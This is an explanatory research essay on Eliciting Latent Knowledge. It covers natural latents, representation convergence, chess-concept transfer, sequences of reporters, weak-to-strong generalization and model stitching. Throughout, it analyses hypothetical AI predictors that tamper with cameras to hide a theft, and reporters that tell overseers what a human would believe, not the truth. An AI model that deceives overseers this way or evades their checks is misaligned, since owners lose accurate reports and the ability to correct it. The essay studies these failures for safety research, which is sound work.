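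Wentworth calls the general version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind learning about the same environment will arrive at mostly the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A world of only 100 objects has 2¹⁰⁰ possible categories, and labelling three objects would still leave 2⁹⁷ of them. A child who learns "dog" from three examples must already have had a short list of candidates, with the adult's concept near the top.

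Children and adults have the same kind of brain, so this is weak evidence about machines. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that engineers can often merge separately trained networks. Their main contribution is a theorem giving conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another agent's model.

### Mediation and redundancy

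Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. In ELK, Alice would be the human and Bob the predictor. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as readings at two places or two times. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ. The two latent variables may be completely different.

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the two observations are independent once we know its value:

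P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Suppose a sealed container of gas has settled to an even temperature. Measuring one pocket of the gas lets us learn about another, well-separated pocket only because they share that temperature. If we already know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one pocket from the motion of the molecules in the other.

A latent satisfies redundancy if each observation alone is enough to work out its value. This means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

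Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A thermometer in either pocket gives the same reading. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) must both be small, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ after seeing X. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. A variable that contains too much, such as the position of every molecule, can easily satisfy mediation but not redundancy, while an empty variable satisfies redundancy but explains nothing. Temperature contains just what the two pockets have in common. *natural latents the concepts* applies the idea to dogs, where the natural latent would summarize the general properties of dogs without the details of any particular dog.

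Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if we can calculate the same quantity from either observation, and the observations are unrelated once we know that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate in most interesting cases.

### The translation theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

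To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Λᴮ. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λᴬ, so if Λᴬ could still vary, learning one would tell us the other, and they wouldn't be independent. So Λᴬ has only one possible value once we know Λᴮ, which makes it a function of Λᴮ.

The redundancy condition is necessary because Alice's guarantee has to cover a Bob who uses X₁ itself as a latent. This choice satisfies mediation trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about it from X₂. Alice must therefore be able to calculate Λᴬ from X₁ alone. Her guarantee also has to cover a Bob who uses X₂, so she must be able to calculate Λᴬ from X₂ alone. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

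If Bob's latent is natural too, each agent can translate the other's latent into its own, and the two variables differ only in how they label the same information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that efficient systems will tend to use such variables. A natural latent contains less information than any other variable that explains the connection between the observations, which suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains more than any other variable that one can recover from each observation separately, which helps when some inputs are missing. This argument is informal, and the theorem doesn't prove that training will favour natural latents.

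An earlier version of the theory allowed latents that stay partly random even for someone who knows every observation, which weakened its guarantees. The post that introduced *Natural Latents* reports a proof that wherever such a latent exists, a deterministic one does too.

### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and notes whether most of the flips in each batch were heads or tails. She doesn't know the coin's bias and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

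The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches usually agree on it. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. We can check this figure roughly. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of this is 6%, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

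In approximate cases, the theorem behind this result bounds the translation error by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So if Bob's model contains the coin's bias and Alice thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", Bob's variable determines hers with little error.

Alice's variable doesn't determine Bob's. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain why the counts are so close. The majority result therefore fails the mediation condition and isn't a natural latent.

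For a case that works in both directions, suppose instead a factory makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. We can tell the kind from either batch with almost no chance of error, and the batches are independent once we know the kind. This makes the kind of coin almost exactly a natural latent. Bob may never have heard of the two kinds and may describe each coin by how its metal is distributed. But if his description fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, it must also determine the coin's kind.

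### Applying the theorem to a stronger predictor

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, whereas ELK is about a predictor that predicts better than the human. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree only about the two observations in question. On an ordinary day, a person and a predictor may well agree about how the pedestal will look at 7:05 and at 7:06. But they disagree in the sort of case that the owner needs to ask about. For the plan that repeatedly accesses a location in memory, the chance that a diamond will appear on screen is 2% under the human model and about 50% under the predictor's.

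The proof needs only part of this agreement: f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still match under Bob's probabilities. A person could therefore be badly wrong about how likely tampering is and still have a translatable concept. But tampering can change which variables are redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras. If the AI rigs one camera, their footage conflicts about the diamond, and there is no shared value to recover. If it rigs both, the footage agrees, but the variable recoverable from either camera is whether a diamond appears on camera, not whether one is there. The theorem then guarantees that the predictor's model determines the appearance of a diamond, which is what the human simulator reports.

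Choosing two parts of the diamond as X₁ and X₂ would avoid this, since either part reveals what the whole is made of. But the human and the predictor share only the sensor readings, so somebody would first have to find those parts in the predictor's model, which is the problem the theorem was supposed to help with.

Allowing approximation creates another problem. Suppose that whether a diamond appears on camera and whether it is there differ in one case out of 1,000, always because of tampering. Knowing one then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, less than a tenth of the error bound in Carol's example. By this measure the two variables are almost identical. But a mapping that confuses them is wrong every time somebody tampers with the camera, and the vault's search procedure will look for plans that involve such tampering. Average error is a sensible measure for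 two people trying to understand each other, but it offers little protection when a procedure searches for the cases where the variables differ.

Even when the conditions hold exactly, the theorem shows only that a translating function exists. It doesn't limit the function's length or the computation it needs. If Bob stores the kind of coin in encrypted form, the encrypted variable still satisfies mediation and determines Alice's variable, but translating it requires breaking the encryption. Training is unlikely to produce encrypted variables. The case where Bob uses X₁ as a latent is more realistic, because a predictor might pass along something close to raw footage, and the translating function would then have to be an entire vision system. ARC's counterexample to the simplicity penalty, in which the direct translator is longer than the human simulator, is therefore consistent with the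 theorem.

The theorem also does not show that training on human labels would find the function, even if the function is short. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they say the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The theorem does rule out the most pessimistic view of underdetermination, on which two agents could make identical forecasts even if their internal models had nothing in common. Any model that explains the observations must contain information about robust, repeated features of the world, such as temperature or a kind of coin. The agreement the theorem assumes is more plausible between two predictors of nearly equal strength than between a person and a much stronger predictor.

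### Do trained networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as trained networks improve, they converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. In its experiments, larger vision models and larger language models were more alike in which items they represented as similar. If the hypothesis is right and human concepts belong to the same shared model, a very strong predictor might be easier to translate than a weak one.

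Their best-known measurement used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, with each image matched to its own caption. Two unrelated models would score about 1%.

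Several groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Greater width inflates some measures even when two models have nothing in common. Greater depth also raises the chance of a good match, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, calculated the best match each time, and rescaled the real score so that anything typical of the shuffled data counted as zero.

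They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

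Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that even the neighbours are very similar. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because no other item is a better match. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of common neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in large collections. In the paper's example, which starts from a photograph of a car, the vision model given enough alternatives picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

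The remaining agreement was coarse. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed about the same. Longer captions increased the agreement between the two kinds of model, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. When they measured ability by reasoning benchmarks, newer models did not continue the upward trend.

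*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate whether a measure is local or global from whether it uses distances, which earlier comparisons had mixed up. Its global measure links all the items into a tree with the smallest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. Larger models agreed more on both local neighbours and the tree, but the trend flattened when the lengths also had to match.

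In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of this dispute comes from using tests of different strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from using a stricter test. About 88% of the tree links that models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the local measure. The loss of the global trend may also be a side effect of correcting the best match over many layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA score still rose with model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

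Coarse agreement might be enough for ELK, because the owner of the vault wants to know whether the diamond is there, and it doesn't matter if the predictor sorts diamonds by angle while people sort them by cut. But high neighbour scores would not show which mapping is right. Genuine footage of a diamond and a perfect fake are neighbours for any model that goes by appearances, so two such models could agree completely without either distinguishing the real thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that alignment between models doesn't settle what their representations are about. *Reality and Practice* adds that the mathematics behind the hypothesis concerns only relations among data, and that the models converge on a statistic of which observations occur together.

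*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. Some of the similarity may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have no concepts, so a high score can come from architecture alone. Shared training data may also explain some of the similarity, since most of these networks learned from human photographs and text.

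The work closest to ELK's predictor is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which tests models that forecast how a scene will change. It presents evidence that having to predict consistently can lead such models toward a shared internal structure, although their architecture limits how similar they become. This is encouraging for matching one predictor to another, but it doesn't establish that their shared structure matches a person's.

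### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so the human chess concepts that researchers found in it can't have come from human data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of these concepts became readable around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The concepts are probably the best evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the game itself seems to have been enough to produce them.

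AlphaZero's concepts overlap only partly with human ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught some of these concepts to grandmasters and published the full results in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They began by looking for signs that AlphaZero's games involve more concepts than human games do. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and measured how many independent dimensions the activations filled. In one late layer, the activations filled 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. This measure is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

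To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a worse one. The method looks for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Such a vector may represent something that AlphaZero chooses moves to increase. Reversing the inequality finds vectors that may represent things it chooses moves to avoid.

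Most candidate concepts were either familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept also had to be easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

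Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
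| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated solutions, which would have helped rule out these explanations.

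The concepts were less alien than one might expect. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Chess players are familiar with provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but not with this combination. The researchers thought that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. They also found its concepts hard to name without oversimplifying. On this evidence, people can learn some of a stronger system's knowledge, but because the filter selected teachable concepts, the study can't show how much of the rest people could learn.

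Evidence from another chess network is less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deep layers. They also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For example, when the best probe was trained on ordinary chess, its accuracy on knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 84% to 72% on Chess960.

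Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's computation becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move. But the network may instead use the human concepts early on and then discard whatever it no longer needs. It may also represent Chess960 positions less well, since it plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. Whichever explanation is right, the early layers are a favourable place to look for these concepts only because they describe facts visible on the board. A predictor has to infer hidden tampering before it can represent it, and it may not complete that inference until after the layers where human concepts are easiest to read.

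## Reducing the problem to a step from a weaker to a stronger predictor

Two predictors of nearly equal strength make mostly the same forecasts, so translating between their concepts should be easier than translating between a person's concepts and those of a much stronger predictor. This suggests a way to divide ontology identification into smaller problems. Suppose researchers already have a direct translator for a predictor M. They train a slightly stronger predictor, M′, and need a direct translator for it. If they can always take this step, they can repeat it until they have a direct translator for a predictor as strong as they like.

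No one seems to have published the one-step problem on its own. It appears in several entries to ARC's 2022 contest as part of a proposed sequence of steps.

### Why start from a predictor instead of a person

Researchers can't record the variables in a person's model of the world. They have only the person's answers, and only for cases the person can judge. But they can record every number in M's internal state, even if they can't interpret most of them, and they can change a number and rerun the model to see what happens. They can also give M and M′ the same footage and plan, for millions of cases if necessary, and compare the two internal states.

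Let z be M's state on some input, z′ the state of M′ on the same input, and R the direct translator for M. Researchers can use the pairs (z, z′) in two ways.

- They can transfer labels, by training a new reporter so that its answer from z′ matches R's answer from z.
- They can map internal variables, by finding a function T that turns z′ into z. The new reporter is then R(T(z′)), which is the old reporter with a converter in front of it.

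Either way, training can include cases that people can't judge, such as the plan that corrupts the camera by repeatedly accessing a location in memory. If M models that mechanism, R can label the case, and training then penalizes the human simulator, unlike when only people supply the labels.

However, another bad reporter can take its place by computing what M would infer and answering from that. Suppose a thief's plan relies on a fact about transistors that M′ has learned and M hasn't. In M's model of the world the diamond is safe, and R reports this faithfully. The direct translator for M′ answers that the diamond is gone, and training penalizes it for differing from R. Mapping variables doesn't avoid this, because a T that perfectly reproduces M's states also reproduces M's mistake. Leaving out cases where the two predictors forecast different footage wouldn't remove this one if the faked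 footage is flawless, because both predictors would forecast the same footage and differ only on what produced it.

One step therefore has the same form as the original problem, with M in place of the human, but the gap is smaller. The two predictors disagree only where M′ has learned something that M hasn't. If M′ is only slightly stronger, such cases may be rare and T may be simple.

Two parts of the original problem remain. The weakest predictor must still be connected to human concepts, and the idea of a "direct translator for M′" still depends on there being a correct match between the states of M′ and those of M, which Christiano and colleagues could not define. Being able to record both sets of states gives researchers more data to test a match against, but not a criterion for which match is correct.

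### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes in the contest for versions of this idea. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, researchers train gradually more complex predictors M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ, with a reporter for each, R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ. They don't penalise the complexity of a whole reporter. They penalise only the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next. Let C(new | old) be the number of bits it takes to describe a new reporter to someone who already has the old one. Training the reporter for Mₖ₊₁ then minimises

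answer loss(Rₖ₊₁) + λ × C(Rₖ₊₁ | Rₖ).

Let Dₖ be the direct translator for Mₖ. The argument that the last reporter will be honest is an induction with two assumptions.

1. Base case: R₁ is D₁.
2. Step condition: C(Dₖ₊₁ | Dₖ) is smaller than C(B | Dₖ) for every bad reporter B that fits the labels for Mₖ₊₁ equally well.

If both hold, R₂ is D₂, so R₃ is D₃, and so on up to Rₙ.

ARC hopes the base case holds because direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions about a sufficiently simple predictor. It hopes the step condition holds because a direct translator contains no model of human reasoning. Turning it into a human simulator means adding one, which always requires at least some fixed amount of extra complexity or computation. Updating the translator should require less and less as successive predictors become more alike, so if the predictors are close enough,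 updating it should require less than turning it into a simulator.

In an example with invented numbers, the human simulator takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each of 20 predictors adds 200 bits to the direct translator.

| Predictor | Translator from scratch | Simulator from scratch | Updating the previous translator | Switching to the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 200 | 1,000 | – | – |
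| M₅ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| M₆ | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| M₂₀ | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

If researchers train a reporter for M₂₀ directly, a simplicity penalty selects the 1,000-bit simulator over the 4,000-bit translator. If they go through the whole sequence, the penalty selects the translator at every step, because updating it takes 200 bits and the simulator takes 1,000. The final translator is still 4,000 bits long, but the penalty no longer applies to the 3,800 bits that the previous reporter already contained.

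ARC notes that this is close to an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, that developers can make a system honest early in training and it will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates, while becoming dishonest would take a larger one. The proposal makes that intuition precise enough to check.

Other contestants built a sequence of increasingly careful human judges instead of a sequence of predictors, but a reporter could satisfy all the judges by simulating one slightly better than the final judge in the sequence.

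### The cost of a sequence, and where it starts

A sequence of predictors must also be competitive. If each predictor takes ten times as much compute to train as the one before, the earlier ones together add only about 11% to the compute needed for the last. If each takes twice as much, they nearly double it. If each takes only 10% more, training 20 predictors takes about nine times as much compute as training the last one alone. So the small steps that make the induction most plausible also add the most compute. Researchers could avoid much of this by saving copies of a single predictor at many points in its training and using those as M₁ to Mₙ, though they couldn't then choose how the predictor changes between copies.

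The base case has its own problem, because a weak predictor may know less than the people who label the training cases. Suppose a labeller notices a scratch on the pedestal and correctly infers that there was a theft, but M₁ misses the theft. The direct translator loses points for reporting M₁'s mistaken belief, while the human simulator gets the answer right by reasoning from the footage as a person would. Training then favours the translator only if its 800-bit advantage in simplicity outweighs its additional errors. M₁ should therefore be simple but well informed about everything in the training questions, or the researchers should train R₁ only on questions M₁ can get right.

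The number of bits needed to switch to the simulator isn't guaranteed to stay fixed either, because the reporter may be able to reuse the predictor's own model of people. If M₁₅ models people so well that the reporter needs only 150 bits to use that model, switching takes fewer bits than the 200-bit update. ARC's reasons for setting aside such weight sharing don't clearly apply here, since the sequence relies entirely on the simulator taking many bits to add.

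### How errors travel along the sequence

If one step goes wrong, the later ones preserve the error. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions from each predictor, so adapting it to the next predictor requires almost no change. Going back to honest translation at M₁₂ would require 12 × 200 = 2,400 bits of change, so the penalty on change that was supposed to protect the translator now protects the simulator. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of keeping the translator, it has about an 82% chance of lasting through all of them.

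The discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification* includes some ideas for limiting such errors, though it concerns extending a reporter to new cases, not new predictors. One commenter attributed the problem to treating a method's guesses as being as good as the original labels, and suggested that confidence should fall as the method moves further from those labels. Later reporters in a sequence would then give less confident answers, which would at least warn the vault's owner.

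One of the post's authors suggested training several predictors and reporters separately and accepting a "yes" only when all of them agree. If their errors were independent, a wrong "yes" would quickly become very unlikely as more were added. But a commenter pointed out that infinitely many different predictors can each be right 99% of the time and all fail on the same 1% of cases. The author proposed giving each predictor a different kind of sensor data. Even so, sequences that start from the same human labels could share any misunderstanding those labels allow.

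Another objection in the same discussion is that repetition can't create information. This is less of a problem for a sequence of predictors, since each predictor can learn more about the world from observations. But what people mean by "diamond" still has to come from the labels and from the assumption that small changes preserve meaning. The sequence depends on that assumption much more than training all at once does.

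### Prediction modes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a counterexample to the step condition. There may be several fundamentally different ways to predict the same observations, which ARC calls modes. In the Game of Life, for example, a model can make predictions in terms of cells or in terms of objects such as gliders, and there may be no obvious model in between.

A predictor can still move from one mode to another without any sudden change in its forecasts. It could run both modes and average the results:

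forecast = (1 − w) × old mode's forecast + w × new mode's forecast.

Training can raise the weight w gradually from zero. When w is 0.01, every forecast probability is within one percentage point of the old mode's, so the new predictor behaves almost exactly like its predecessor. But its internal state now contains a second complete description of the world, and a direct translator needs a second dictionary to read that description.

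Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this dictionary takes 3,000 bits. The reporter has three options.

| What the reporter does with the new mode | Added bits |
|---|---|
| translates it honestly | 3,000 |
| simulates a human whenever the answer depends on it | 1,000 |
| ignores it and reads only the old mode | 0 |

At first, a reporter that doesn't use the new mode incurs the smallest penalty and loses little accuracy. As w grows, the predictor relies more on the new mode for things the old one gets wrong, and the reporter's score starts to fall. Adding the simulator then incurs a smaller penalty than adding the dictionary. Smaller steps don't help, because reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the change in the forecasts but doesn't shorten the dictionary.

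ARC expects the resulting reporter to translate honestly in some cases and simulate a human in others, depending on how the predictor represents the relevant knowledge. This mixture may be harder to detect than a plain human simulator. Suppose the old mode describes solid objects and the new one describes the physics of transistors. The reporter could answer correctly about every theft that involves a crowbar. An owner who had tested it on hundreds of ordinary thefts would have good reason to trust it, but it would fail on an attack through the camera's electronics.

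The counterexample needs the new dictionary to be longer than the human simulator. If the dictionary took 800 bits, the step would need four times as many bits as usual, and the penalty would still favor the translator. So a different mode breaks the induction only if it is also very hard to put into human terms.

### An internal translator

One reply is that a predictor with two modes may need to translate between them to make its predictions. ARC's example is a predictor that simulates some regions of the Game of Life with cells and others with gliders. When an important region needs more detail, it converts the gliders there into cells. If a predictor contains such a translator, the reporter might be able to use it instead of learning its own. It could convert the new mode's description into the old mode's and then apply the dictionary it already has. If pointing to the translator took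 100 bits, the step would require 100 bits instead of 3,000.

ARC answers that its counterexample already assumes translation is more complex than either mode. Given that, it seems easy to assume that a predictor gains more from using bits to improve its new mode than from using them for an internal translator. Training would then improve the new mode until the old one was unnecessary, and no translator would form.

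This story is coherent, which is enough for worst-case analysis, but it depends on how the two modes cooperate. If the predictor only averages their forecasts, it doesn't need a translator. But if each mode detects different evidence, the predictor can do better by sharing that evidence between them. For example, a mode that models the camera's electronics might detect tampering, and a mode that models thieves would forecast their behaviour more accurately with this information. In a predictor of ordinary life, the modes would often detect different evidence, so some internal translation is likely, though perhaps only for the facts that matter most to its forecasts.

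Even a good internal translator may work in the wrong direction. Turning gliders into cells is easy because each glider has a known pattern. But if the new mode is the one with cells, the reporter has to recognise gliders in a grid. It could guess an arrangement of gliders, convert it into cells and compare the result with the predictor's grid. Trying many guesses takes computation, though, so a penalty on computation would count against this method.

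### Passing labels to a stronger model

Researchers have tested both ways of taking a single step. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of label transfer called weak-to-strong generalization.

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task.
2. Have it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Fine-tune a larger model on those labels.
4. Compare the larger model with the small one, and with a copy of itself trained on correct labels.

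As in the tests on quirky models, the score is the share of a gap that the larger model recovers. Here the gap is between the small model and the copy trained on correct labels. A student that reproduces its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, should score zero, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the new reporter simulates the old predictor.

The larger models usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability and with an extra loss term that rewarded confidence in its own answers, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues also tried passing labels up through models of intermediate size, which is the closest of these experiments to a sequence of reporters. The intermediate models helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on the other tasks.

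*DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the result to the stronger student's better internal representations, and applies the method to biological reasoning by selecting the most useful parts of a noisy set of labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training elicits features from the strong model's latent knowledge. If this is right, a few mistaken labels matter little when the strong model already has a feature close to the concept the labels were meant to capture, because training finds that feature more easily than one that also fits the mistakes.

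This is encouraging for ordinary concepts, but the method could fail in ARC's hard cases, where the strong model has no such feature or has one that takes thousands of bits to read. Burns and colleagues warned that a small model's errors may be harder to imitate than a person's. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so "what a person would say" may be at least as easy for a very strong one to learn as the truth. After the first step in the sequence, the teacher is a predictor's reporter instead of a person, which might reduce this danger. But the first step still uses human labels, and none of these experiments matches the variables of one model to those of another.

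### Mapping one network's variables onto another's

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, built the converter T from the start of this section. They used three pairs of language models, each consisting of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They ran both models on the same text and recorded the internal state of each at one layer. Then they fitted an affine map in each direction, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

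large model's state ≈ (small model's state) × P + b.

Training minimised the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty when applying one map and then the other changed the state. An affine map can compute much less by itself than the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks.

The researchers tested the maps by starting a computation in one model, converting the state, and finishing the computation in the other model. The table shows each combination's error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower numbers are better.

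| Pair of models | Small alone | Large alone | Starts in small, finishes in large | Starts in large, finishes in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models work, so the two halves have much in common, but none outperforms the small model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result and that the two models use their internal states too differently for an affine map to recover the larger one's full ability. One would expect this from a T that reproduces the weaker predictor's state, with the same missing information.

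Converting a state into the other model's form and back gives a rough idea of how much information the larger model has that the smaller one lacks. When the researchers did this with the small model's state, the loss rose by less than 1% in every pair. With the large model's state, it rose by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the smaller model's state has fewer dimensions and can't hold everything. But a reporter for the stronger predictor would have to translate the kind of information lost here without help from the old reporter.

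The closest result to a sequence of reporters comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained probes on the 70M Pythia model, converted the 160M model's states into the smaller model's form, and applied the probes to them without retraining. Averaged over eight yes-or-no datasets, the probes did about as well as ones trained directly on the larger model. R(T(z′)) therefore works here, at least when the smaller model already represents the concept.

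They also measured how much work a transferred component saves. A sparse autoencoder was clearly worse after conversion than one trained on the larger model. But starting further training from the converted version took 30–50% less compute to reach high accuracy on the Pythia pair. The features it picks out also moved less during this training than they did from a random start. This supports the idea that updating an old translation takes less work than learning a new one. However, compute isn't the same as description length, and even a 50% saving is much less than the example with 200-bit steps assumes.

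To separate structural features from semantic ones, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic if it wasn't. For example, a feature that responds to the last comma in a list is structural, and one that responds to food is semantic. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use most of their additional dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

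"Diamond" is a semantic concept, so the all-or-nothing pattern is a warning for ELK. The same pattern appeared when they transferred directions that make a model reply in a particular language. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for languages more common in the data. A reporter could therefore transfer well for familiar objects and fail on rare ones, even when its average score is high.

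In all three pairs, the models shared a family and a tokenizer. A developer building a sequence of predictors could arrange the same, so this isn't an unfair advantage. However, nothing in the experiments suggests that the models in any pair differed in their mode of prediction.

### Translation without matched inputs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked on a harder problem. They learned to translate one model's text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the meaning of a passage, into another's without using any passage embedded by both models.

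Their method, vec2vec, passes embeddings from both models through a shared intermediate space. Training requires that

- an embedding survives being converted into the shared space and back;
- an embedding survives being translated into the other model's space and back;
- passages that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards;
- another network can't distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.

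For each pair of models, they used embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. They then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the right passage. When they translated from a model called GTR to one called Granite, which has a different architecture, the closest candidate was correct 99% of the time, compared with 0% without translation.

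The results were much worse on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, the success rate from GTR to Granite fell to 51%, and the rate from GTR to another model, E5, fell from 84% to 1%. One pair, GTE and Stella, stayed at 100%, but these models share an architecture, and their embeddings already matched on ordinary text without translation. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a follow-up that uses simpler, linear transformations.

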